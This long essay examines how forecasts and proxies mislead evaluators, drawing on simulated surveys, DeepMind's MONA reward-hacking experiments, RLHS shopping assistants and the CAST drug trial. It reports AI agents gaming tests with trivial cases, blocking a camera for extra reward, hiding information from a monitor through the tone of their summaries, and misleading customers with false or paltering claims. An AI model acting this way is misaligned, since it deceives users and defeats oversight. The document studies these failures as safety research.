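Averages are often easier to predict than individuals, but a model that predicts individuals fairly well can still get the average effect wrong. Suppose people's average belief is 70 without a message and 72 with it. A model that predicts 60 and 62 is off by 10 both times but gets the effect right. A model that predicts 70 and 78 is much closer to people's answers but overestimates the effect by a factor of four.

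Li and Ji found that judging a simulation by how well it predicts individual answers can mislead researchers who try to improve it. Showing the models examples of similar people's answers gave the lowest individual errors but made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For actions, the error in Claude 3 Haiku's estimated effects rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Asking the models to reason from values to beliefs to behavior reduced the errors in estimated effects in eight of nine cases, but a researcher who looked only at individual answers would not have reliably chosen this method.

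The errors were largest for actions. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with action. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the model reasoned from values to behavior. These answers seem to reflect an assumption that people who change their minds also change what they do. When Li and Ji told the model that behavior usually changes less than attitudes, the error fell by about 2 points for one treatment, barely changed for another, and rose by 8 points for a third.

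### Effects that arrive soon and stay small

All of these forecasters predicted outcomes that researchers could measure fairly soon. Even four weeks is a short time in which to judge a habit. Milkman and colleagues could still measure a significant effect for only 8% of the gym programs after they ended, so a judge who correctly forecast the first four weeks could have badly overrated a program's lasting value.

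The outcomes could also vary only within a limited range. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person in a group of 1,000 can move the group's average by at most 0.1 points, and a person can make only so many gym visits in a week. Forecasters who do well on such outcomes have not shown that they can judge an action whose expected value depends mostly on a small chance of disaster.

The researchers told the forecasters which outcome to predict. An overseer has to decide which outcomes matter, and may miss harm through a causal path nobody modeled. If tutoring raised grades by keeping children up late, a judge could forecast the effect on grades perfectly and never consider the lost sleep.

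## DeepMind's MONA experiments: approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed MONA to stop AI agents from learning harmful plans that their overseers can't recognize as harmful. It trains an agent on an overseer's forecasts, whereas the forecasters in the studies above judged programs that other people had designed.

The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In any situation, ordinary training favors the action that maximizes

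immediate reward + expected sum of later rewards

MONA favors the action that maximizes

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval replaces the later rewards, which never count toward the current action, so the optimization is myopic, or short-sighted. To train a neural network this way, the programmer splits each recorded run into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and then trains as usual.

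MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a plan gets a high reward while doing what the designer did not want, and at least two of its steps are necessary for that reward. Suppose an agent that earns money for its owner discovers that it can profit by emailing malicious software. The owner scans outgoing code, so ordinary training rewards the agent for whatever gets past the scanner, such as compressing the code first. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer sees a good reason for it, so the overseer doesn't need to have thought of the trick.

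MONA changes which strategy earns the highest average reward, whereas the luck correction in poker left every strategy's average unchanged. MONA also removes the noise of later outcomes from the reward, but this is a side effect that Farquhar and colleagues don't rely on in their argument.

The MONA paper proves the point about incentives by tracing how an action can affect the quantity that training maximizes. In ordinary training, an action affects every later situation and reward, so the agent can gain by controlling any of them. With MONA, it can gain only by controlling the immediate reward, the approval, and the situation right after its action. It still has a reason to make the action look good to the overseer.

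### Ten copies of one easy test

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Gemini was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer.

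Both training methods used the same rewards, but the reward for the program counted toward the choice of tests only under ordinary training. Under MONA, the score for the tests therefore served as the approval.

After about 500 rounds, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, its test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. This also took eight fewer characters than sorting the list, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the agent usually repeated one test and wrote a program that always returned the same answer.

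The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. Easy tests scored as well as thorough ones, so the agent had no incentive to make its own tests either more thorough or easier. Having no incentive to make them easier was probably enough here because the untrained model's tests were already usually correct, though somewhat narrow.

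In another two-step task, involving loan applications, the model learned through ordinary training to pass on information it was supposed to leave out, in a form its monitor did not detect. It did not learn to do this when trained with MONA.

### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a simple game on a 4 × 4 grid. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole, and otherwise lasts up to 50 steps. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but it can earn more if it first blocks the camera's view with one box and then pushes both boxes into the hole.

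An honest delivery that takes 6 steps earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. Blocking the camera and delivering both boxes in 20 steps earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, which is more than the game allows, so blocking the camera always earns more if there is time to deliver both boxes.

To simulate a good overseer, the researchers wrote a second reward that gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. Under this ideal reward, the 20-step trick is worth −0.20. They calculated the best policy for this reward and used its value function as the approval. An agent that looked only one step ahead, guided by this approval, delivered a single box, while an agent with a long horizon blocked the camera.

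Neural networks trained with PPO showed the same contrast, averaged over ten trials. The researchers also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behavior from scratch, so MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole game, so that the agent plans with real rewards for a few steps and relies on approval for what comes later. Longer horizons led to more hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. A designer who didn't know how complicated the easiest trick was would have to guess, and err toward a short horizon.

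An agent that looks further ahead can end up with less total reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead sees totals of −9 and 9, so it takes the second path and gets −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example with the same totals to explain why they can't prove that a shorter horizon always rules out longer hacks.

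### Noisy approval in a predictable world

The researchers then made the simulated overseer less accurate by adding random errors to the exact value function, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. As the errors grew, the one-step agent did the intended task less consistently, and a longer horizon was needed for good performance. Even with large errors, some horizons gave strong performance without hacking.

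The one-step agent is sensitive to errors because its choices have similar values. A detour that adds two steps lowers the value by only 0.02. If the overseer's errors for two actions are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the overseer rates the detour above the direct route about 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels tested, this happens about 49% of the time, so the approval gives almost no guidance. A longer horizon probably helps because the agent's planning then includes the real reward for a delivery a few steps away.

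Very noisy approval was also less safe than no approval. With approval set to zero everywhere, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than it did with approval errors of 0.9.

These errors average zero over the whole value function. But the researchers added them to the function itself, so the error for a given situation appears to stay the same throughout training, which makes it a bias. The errors were still fairly harmless because they were independent of each other. An overseer who overrated every situation with a blocked camera could do much more damage with smaller errors.

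The experiment tests a poor judge in a predictable game. Farquhar and colleagues describe a game in which chance affects only the starting position. After that, each action has one possible result, so there is no leftover variance. The main experiments also used value iteration, which calculates values directly from the rules of the game instead of sampling outcomes, so luck did not affect even ordinary training.

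To test whether approval helps with unpredictability, the researchers would need the opposite setup, with an overseer who judges well in an unpredictable environment. For example, each push could fail at random, with odds the overseer knew.

None of the three environments was chaotic or heavy-tailed. The programming and loan tasks had some randomness, because a language model picks its words partly by chance. But they lasted only two steps, so tiny differences had little time to grow. The rewards were also limited, with a program's test score between 0 and 1, a loan decision worth 1 or −1, and a game of Camera Dropbox worth at most 2. The experiments are good evidence that MONA changes an agent's incentives, but not that approval avoids the limits set by chaos.

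Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent acts optimally if the overseer's approval equals the expected sum of later rewards under the best policy. This follows because immediate reward plus that approval is exactly what ordinary training tries to maximize. In theory, luck wouldn't affect a perfect overseer's approval, because it depends on expected rewards, not realized ones.

### How accurate forecasts bring the hacking back

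The proof shows that the agent's policy is best for whichever reward the overseer forecasts. If the overseer in Camera Dropbox perfectly forecast the recorded reward, which counts both boxes, the plan to block the camera would be worth 1.80 and the honest plan 0.94. The overseer would then approve of the first push toward the camera, and a one-step agent would learn the full plan to block it. MONA avoided this in the experiment because the overseer's approval was based on the ideal reward.

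The researchers saw a similar failure when they based approval on outcomes in the loan task. After the agent summarized an application, a frozen language model made the decision, and the score for that decision became the agent's approval. Training never credited the agent for its own later decisions, so it had no incentive to coordinate with them. But it still learned to convey the forbidden information to the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone.

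Collecting more outcomes would not have helped. Averaging the score over many decisions by the frozen model would estimate the expected score very accurately, but the agent could still raise that average by hiding information in its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues therefore insist that the overseer judge a plan without seeing its consequences.

They rank six ways to produce approval, from safest to least safe:

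| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Overseer predicts how useful the action will be | Rules out plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Overseer delegates the prediction to a stronger forecaster | The forecaster may reward a hack that the overseer misses |
| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
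| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | Brings back most hacks that work in the simulator |
| Agent finishes the task in reality | Same incentives as ordinary training |

Prediction markets, where traders bet on what will happen and the prices serve as forecasts, fall in the third row. The paper allows them but warns that traders in the loan task might notice the hidden information and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

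About three months after publishing the paper, the researchers took the stricter position that an overseer must not use a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to see the future and then rate the outcome. The same objection applies to hindsight feedback, in which people rate an action after seeing its simulated results.

The two positions are compatible if the overseer uses the market only to help understand the plan. A forecast of 1.80 in Camera Dropbox is more than one box can earn, so it might prompt the overseer to investigate and find the blocked camera. An overseer who used the forecast directly as approval would reward the agent for blocking the camera. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases. It protects the agent's training from luck, but whether it prevents hacking depends on what the market forecasts and how the overseer uses the forecast.

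### A learned overseer that barely trained

A real overseer won't have an exact value function. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing it with one learned from examples. One statistical model estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behavior, and another estimated the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

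| Training | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the intended task | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from result files that DeepMind released. Heath did not retrain those agents, so these rows confirm what the original experiment found but don't independently replicate it.

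The learned overseer's 0% hacking rate is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. At 50 steps per game, 1,536 training steps amount to only about 31 full games. The agent's average return was −0.363, and a game in which it delivers nothing has a return of −0.50. If the agent delivered nothing in 88% of games and one box in the rest, the average would be between about −0.38 and −0.32, so it was probably running out of time in most games.

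Most of Heath's results also come from a single run of each setup. With a million training steps, the agent might learn the intended task or learn to exploit mistakes in the learned overseer. A useful first check would be to run ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent also failed to hack, the results would not show that the learned overseer prevents hacking.

Heath's overseer also needed examples of hacking to learn from, so someone had to be able to recognize hacking. That is easy in Camera Dropbox, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize it.

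### Moves that no overseer would approve

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that looked like a mistake to top professionals. The move, now known as Move 37, turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because an overseer would have given it low approval.

For tasks where the reward might be wrong, the researchers accept losing brilliant discoveries in order to avoid reward hacks. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. On a vaguer task, an agent that finds a strange way to earn a high reward may have discovered something brilliant or found a flaw in the reward, and people may not be able to tell which.

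A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval is the exact expected value of letting an expert take over after the agent's next action. The agent can choose the best next action at every step, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that it will do at least as well as the expert. For instance, if the expert sometimes takes a detour in Camera Dropbox, the agent can skip it. The agent may also work faster than a person, or explain a new idea well enough for the overseer to approve it.

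MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the stored answer, without planning ahead when it wrote the tests. Farquhar and colleagues say that people can usually detect such hacks more easily, and that designers should make each step small enough to judge accurately. The penalty for long programs also discouraged this hack.

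Rewarding an agent for each step a judge approves can still make its results worse. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on a video-editing agent whose reward combined a judge's score for individual steps with a score for the final result. After about 30 rounds of training, the judge's scores kept rising while the results got worse. The agent overused behavior that the judge scored highly and ran out of turns, so 44.1% of its attempts ended before it finished, compared with 0.3% when the reward used only the final result. Unlike MONA, this setup still counted the final result toward the reward, but MONA's overseer could have the same weakness as the judge.

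Phasing out the judge's score between rounds 20 and 30 largely fixed the problem. On three kinds of task, the agent then did about as well as one trained only on results, scoring 0.568 on average against 0.559. On a fourth, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, against 0.050. In this case the judge was useful early in training, and real outcomes later corrected its errors, which MONA doesn't allow.

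Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, which they think developers can still monitor and fix. Some developers still reward only outcomes. *T1* (2026) describes an agent for long tasks in a computer terminal that gets one reward at the end, based on how many tests it has passed. Training credits that reward to the whole run, with none for individual turns. The developers had to watch for runs that grew longer just to pass more tests. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), rewarding only the final result leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained, so agents can find shortcuts. The survey lists MONA among the possible remedies.

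### Ngo's arguments against myopic training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued against this kind of training in 2020. His first objection was that judging actions in advance is much harder than judging results. A simple program can tell who won a game of Go, but to approve AlphaGo's moves one by one, an overseer would have to understand the game better than AlphaGo. Someone rating an email before sending it can't use the reply to see whether it worked.

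Ngo also points out that any approval function has an equivalent ordinary reward. If M is the approval for an action, counting its immediate reward, and future rewards are not discounted, the equivalent reward is

R = M(this action) − M(best next action)

In Camera Dropbox, suppose M is the exact value of each action under the ideal reward. The final push of a delivery has a value of 0.99, and the step before it 0.98. The formula gives 0.98 − 0.99 = −0.01 for that earlier step, which is the penalty for taking a step. The formula gives back the ideal reward for every action, including the penalty for a second box. An agent trained on that reward in the ordinary way would have no reason to block the camera either.

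The experiment therefore shows that MONA can avoid a hack when the reward remains flawed but the approval is good, not that approval is better than a corrected reward. MONA's practical value depends on whether people find it easier to judge each step well than to write a reward without flaws.

A researcher who later co-authored MONA argued in reply to Ngo that they do. A small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophe the best available plan, but a small mistake in approval seldom does, because the overseer would have to approve of the steps that lead there. Suppose a hack takes five steps, each 0.02 worse than the alternative, and the overseer's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each bad step then looks better than its alternative about 8% of the time, and all five do about three times in a million.

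This protection disappears if the errors share a cause, and Ngo gives a reason to think they might. He imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favor of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, reads the propaganda in the prediction and is persuaded by it. The overseer then approves the first paragraph, and training reinforces the whole plan.

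An overseer who predicts the book only in outline might avoid the propaganda, but Ngo argues that such an overseer couldn't train a very capable agent, because useful plans also depend on details. To approve the right nuts and bolts for a rocket, the overseer has to foresee how the agent will use them months later.

Defenders of myopic training reply that the overseer can be more capable than the agent, for example by taking longer over each decision or by using AI assistants that criticize each other's proposals. They accept that an agent trained this way may still think about the long term. Farquhar and colleagues agree, and say that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that an agent won't attempt it for other reasons.

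## Shopping assistants rewarded for customers' expectations

In Ngo's example of the novel, the agent's writing persuades the overseer to approve of it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a simpler version of this problem in shopping assistants. Customers relied on the assistants for product information and then rated the assistants, so a false claim could raise both the customer's expectations and the assistant's reward. The products' features were fixed, so chaos played no part.

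Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the chatbot's responses, and training makes the preferred kinds of response more likely. A rating given right after a conversation depends partly on the rater's forecast of how useful the advice will be, so it works as an approval-based reward. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) simulates what happens after the conversation and shows the judge the result before asking for a rating.

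### Whose beliefs go into the forecast

Liang and colleagues define two ways to value a conversation. Both use EU(s, z), the customer's average future utility when the world is in state s and the customer leaves the conversation in state of mind z. The state s includes facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The state of mind z matters because it affects what the customer buys.

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

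hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b is the customer's belief about the world after the conversation. P is the belief of a world model, a program that simulates outcomes, given its own information w.

The assistant's words change z, so they can change b and raise the foresight value without changing any facts. If the designers keep the conversation out of w, the assistant's words can't change P. The words still affect the hindsight value through the customer's purchase, as they should for the assistant to learn to give good advice.

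The hindsight value is also an expected value, despite its name. It averages over states of the world that are possible in the simulator, and calculating it doesn't require anyone to buy anything.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a judge who sees enough of the future will have nearly the same preferences as one who sees all of it. If each step's reward is between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a judge who sees 50 steps ahead misjudges the difference between two assistants by at most 2 × 0.9⁵¹/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.09. The proof assumes the judge sees accurate outcomes, so it does not cover a faulty simulator.

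### Why more ratings don't help

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a purchase is worth +1 if the set has it and −1 if it doesn't. The shop has a cheap set without 8K and a more expensive one whose description doesn't mention the resolution. Sixty-five percent of sets like the expensive one have 8K.

An honest assistant explains all this. The customer buys the expensive set and expects 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, which is also the true average. A dishonest assistant claims that the cheap set has 8K. A customer who is 90% sure of this expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, buys the cheap set and gets −1.

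| Assistant's reply | Customer's expected value | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| False | 0.8 | −1 |

Rewarding expectations favors the false reply by 0.5, while rewarding outcomes favors the honest one by 1.3.

Suppose customers' ratings vary around these expectations in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one customer rates each reply, the false reply gets the higher rating about 76% of the time. If 25 customers rate each reply, the false reply has the higher average more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging more ratings reduces the random error that sometimes lets the honest reply score higher.

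One real purchase is more informative than any number of ratings of the false reply. Customers overrate that reply by 1.8, and outcomes between −1 and +1 have a standard deviation of at most 1, so the earlier formula gives a break-even point of at most 1/1.8², or about 0.3 trials.

That formula treats the judge's bias as fixed, but here training increases it. Customers overrate an assistant's advice by an average of 0.18 if 10% of its replies contain the false claim, and by 1.44 if training raises that share to 80%. A developer who tested the customers' forecasts before training would have found them much more accurate than they later became.

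### What the assistants learned

Liang and colleagues tested advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the customer chose among three products, and only the assistant had information about their features. Each product had eight features, and its description could list a feature as present or absent, or leave it out.

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small language models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants at two stores, chose a product or bought nothing, and then picked the store it preferred. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each assistant and used 10,000 for training and the rest for validation.

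With immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared the stores without learning how its purchases had turned out. With partial hindsight, it first learned whether the product it bought met its requirement. The researchers trained some assistants with PPO and others with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model.

These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. True utility ranges from −1 to 1, and the satisfaction scores are rescaled ratings with a maximum of 1.

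| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced nearly perfect satisfaction but bad purchases. PPO led to significantly worse purchases than DPO, probably because it keeps trying new replies and so finds more ways to exploit the judge's errors. Hindsight feedback made true utility positive, even when the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes.

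In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest 8K television. The description of a $1,010 set didn't give its resolution, but the assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed the set had 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set that did have 8K.

A follow-up by the same research group measured how common such claims were. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each, changing only the assistant's information about the cheapest product. This table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted:

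| Assistant's information about the feature | Before training | After training on immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Left out | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so when the assistant claimed that a product had the feature, its information supported the claim 73% of the time before training but only 39% afterward. A claim made at random would be right 33% of the time. A customer who knew this would mostly ignore the assistant, so the false claims earn high ratings only from customers who trust it too much.

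The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims more than it had made those beliefs less accurate.

Checking each statement for accuracy would not catch all the harm. The follow-up also studied paltering, misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. Paltering was associated with a drop in the customer's utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. These figures come from a regression, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of the drop.

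### Tests with people and larger panels

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. The participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
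| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, although true utility differed by 0.59, or about 5.6 standard errors. An evaluator with only the first ratings would have missed this difference. The researchers told participants what requirements to shop for, and the assistants' answers were written in advance, so the study doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real shop.

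The researchers also checked whether the simulated customer judged as people do. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, it chose the same store as the majority every time. But ten scenarios are few enough that a judge who agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would match all ten about one time in 20.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used 20 simulated customers with different personalities instead of a single judge. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, the customers voted on each pair, and the models trained on the winners. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for the first model and from 2.28% to 2.41% for the second. Across 1,024 test products, the number of misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 15 for the first model and from about 23 to 25 for the second, so both increases could easily be chance.

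El and Zou found larger changes when the models wrote social media posts and also learned from the audience's written comments. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts for the first model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the second. Training on an audience's approval therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful, but a panel of 20 didn't reliably prevent that drop in truthfulness.

### What hindsight can miss

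Partial hindsight covers only the product that the customer bought. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, so the customer bought it. It had the right racks, and the customer had no way to learn that it cost $180 more than necessary. Showing the judge the details of every product would reveal the cheaper model.

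The simulator can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to manipulate the simulator's errors, since they don't depend on what it says. But they can still raise its reward. Suppose the simulator gives one brand's televisions a 90% chance of having 8K, when only 20% do. Recommending that brand earns an average reward of 0.8 in simulation, but the true average is −0.6. Training would favor the recommendation even if the assistant never made a false statement.

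### The dispute over hindsight feedback

Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS in the MONA paper. They classify sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, as a single-step reward hack, a kind that MONA doesn't prevent. The false claim about the television is also a single-step hack, so MONA would reward it just as ordinary RLHF does if the overseer were a trusting customer.

Farquhar and colleagues still expect foresight to be safer for future superhuman models, provided other methods deal with single-step hacks. One such method is scalable oversight, which helps people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone. They worry that feedback based on outcomes, even simulated ones, rewards multi-step plans that the judge doesn't understand, as it did in their loan experiment.

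Suppose an assistant sells a television without 8K and later tells the customer to change a setting so that the menu displays "8K". If the simulated customer checks only the menu, hindsight feedback rewards the whole plan. An overseer with accurate product information would reject the first step. Hindsight feedback addresses cases where the agent misleads the judge about what will happen, while MONA addresses those where the agent gets a good-looking result in a way the overseer wouldn't approve.

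The two sides also assume different judges. The customer in the shopping task knows only what the assistant says about the products, whereas MONA's overseer can do independent research. An overseer who looked up the cheap television would value the false reply at −1 without seeing or simulating a purchase. Such research would solve the shopping problem and keep MONA's protection against multi-step plans, but it requires a source of information that the agent doesn't control and an overseer who can understand it.

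The published experiments don't settle the dispute. The conference version of RLHS (Liang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) still covers only shopping, restaurant and course tasks, which don't test whether an agent would set up a misleading outcome over many steps. MONA's experiments don't test whether an agent could talk its overseer into approving a bad action. Heath tried several kinds of imperfect approval, but in a grid game where the agent can't talk to the overseer.

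### Averaging many simulated futures

Averaging simulated outcomes could also reduce the noise in the reward. In the television example, the reward for the honest reply is +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. The average of 100 independent simulations has a standard error of about 0.1, and no customer has to buy the wrong set. Liang and colleagues repeatedly sample states of the world during training, so their method already averages over luck across many conversations. Their shopping experiments provide little evidence of how well this would work in a noisy or chaotic setting, because most of the relevant facts were fixed.

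Averaging each assistant's outcomes before the judge compares the two assistants could correct a bias as well as reduce noise. Suppose one assistant's advice always gives a utility of 0.5, while another's gives +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.4. A judge who sees one outcome from each assistant and picks the better one will choose the second assistant 70% of the time. A judge who sees each assistant's average over many simulations will nearly always choose the first.

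*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a related reward, which scores a chatbot's reply by sampling simulated conversations that might follow it. Training favors replies that lead to better conversations. This helps the chatbot plan ahead, but MONA's objection also applies because the reward depends on simulated outcomes.

More simulations would bring the average closer to the simulator's own expected value, but they would not correct a simulator that overrates one brand's televisions.

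## Heart drugs approved on a proxy: the CAST trial

The shopping assistants earned high ratings by misleading the customers who judged them, but experts can also misjudge an action because they overlook one of its effects. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), run for the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

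### Why doctors expected the drugs to save lives

Heart-attack survivors often have premature ventricular beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors reasoned that because these beats predict death, drugs that suppress them should save lives.

Both premises had good support. DeMets and Friedman cite research linking an increase in premature beats to a fourfold higher death rate in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. A pilot study had shown that three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats without major toxicity. But the cardiologist James Maloney writes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) that the pilot had only about 500 patients and was not designed to compare the drugs' safety.

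US regulators had approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also used them widely against premature beats that seemed benign. By April 1989, the drugs' manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

The number of premature beats served as a proxy endpoint, a quantity that is quick to measure and stands in for the outcome people care about. A drug's effect on a proxy is only part of its effect on survival:

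effect on deaths = effect through premature beats + effect through everything else

Doctors assumed that the first term was a large benefit and that the second was close to zero. The fourfold difference in death rates didn't establish either assumption. If damaged heart muscle causes both the premature beats and the deaths, the beats will predict death even though suppressing them doesn't prevent it.

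There were reasons for doubt before CAST. DeMets and Friedman note that earlier trials had not shown such drugs to reduce deaths. Beta blockers, another kind of heart drug, improved survival in these patients, but Maloney says this was apparently unrelated to suppressing premature beats. Someone who judged drugs only by the proxy would have missed that benefit.

### A trial designed to find a benefit

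CAST enrolled people who had had a heart attack six days to two years earlier and who had at least six premature heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms. Their average age was 61, and 18% were women, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs during a screening period of about three weeks. Only those whose premature beats fell by at least 80% could continue, and the investigators excluded anyone whose arrhythmia got worse. By March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 patients screened had passed. The investigators randomly assigned each one to a drug that had worked for that patient or to a matching placebo. The screening made CAST a fair test of the doctors' reasoning, because the drugs had already reduced the proxy, premature beats, in everyone who went on to take them.

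The investigators planned to enroll 4,400 patients and follow them for three years. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in sudden deaths, and they chose a one-sided statistical test, which tests only for a benefit. Before enrollment began, the independent board that monitored the trial asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a warning boundary for harm. DeMets and Friedman say the board did not expect to need the boundary.

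In September 1988, the board saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. It didn't know which group was taking the drugs, and it took no action because these deaths were only about 5% of the number it expected by the end of the trial. By April 1989 it knew which group was taking the drugs, and it stopped the use of encainide and flecainide. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recorded 56 deaths among 730 patients on these drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo, after an average of ten months.

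The final count in 1991 covered slightly more patients:

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiac arrest from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac death or arrest | 17 | 5 |
| Noncardiac death | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) states that all 89 of these patients died, but DeMets and Friedman's breakdown shows that doctors resuscitated eight of them, seven in the drug group and one in the placebo group.

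### The effect that the doctors left out

In 1991 the investigators still didn't know how the drugs had killed people. The leading explanation today is that the drugs slow the heart's electrical signals by blocking the flow of sodium into its cells. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) explains that in muscle with a poor blood supply, a slowed signal can circle back and set off the same tissue again. This re-entry can start a fatal arrhythmia. The drugs could therefore reduce the number of premature beats while making the remaining ones more dangerous.

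Computer simulations support this account. *Electrophysiological and anatomical factors determine arrhythmic risk in acute myocardial ischaemia* (Martinez-Navarro, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured how long heart cells need before they can respond to another signal. Cells deprived of blood needed 50 milliseconds longer than healthy ones. Blocking a quarter of the sodium current increased this gap to 140 milliseconds, and blocking half increased it to 330. Larger gaps make re-entry more likely. In a model of the heart's lower chambers, blocking half the current made re-entry much easier to trigger from some places and harder from others.

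These simulations show how the harm could happen, but not how large it would be at ordinary doses. The researchers estimate that flecainide blocks a quarter of the current only at five times its highest usual blood concentration.

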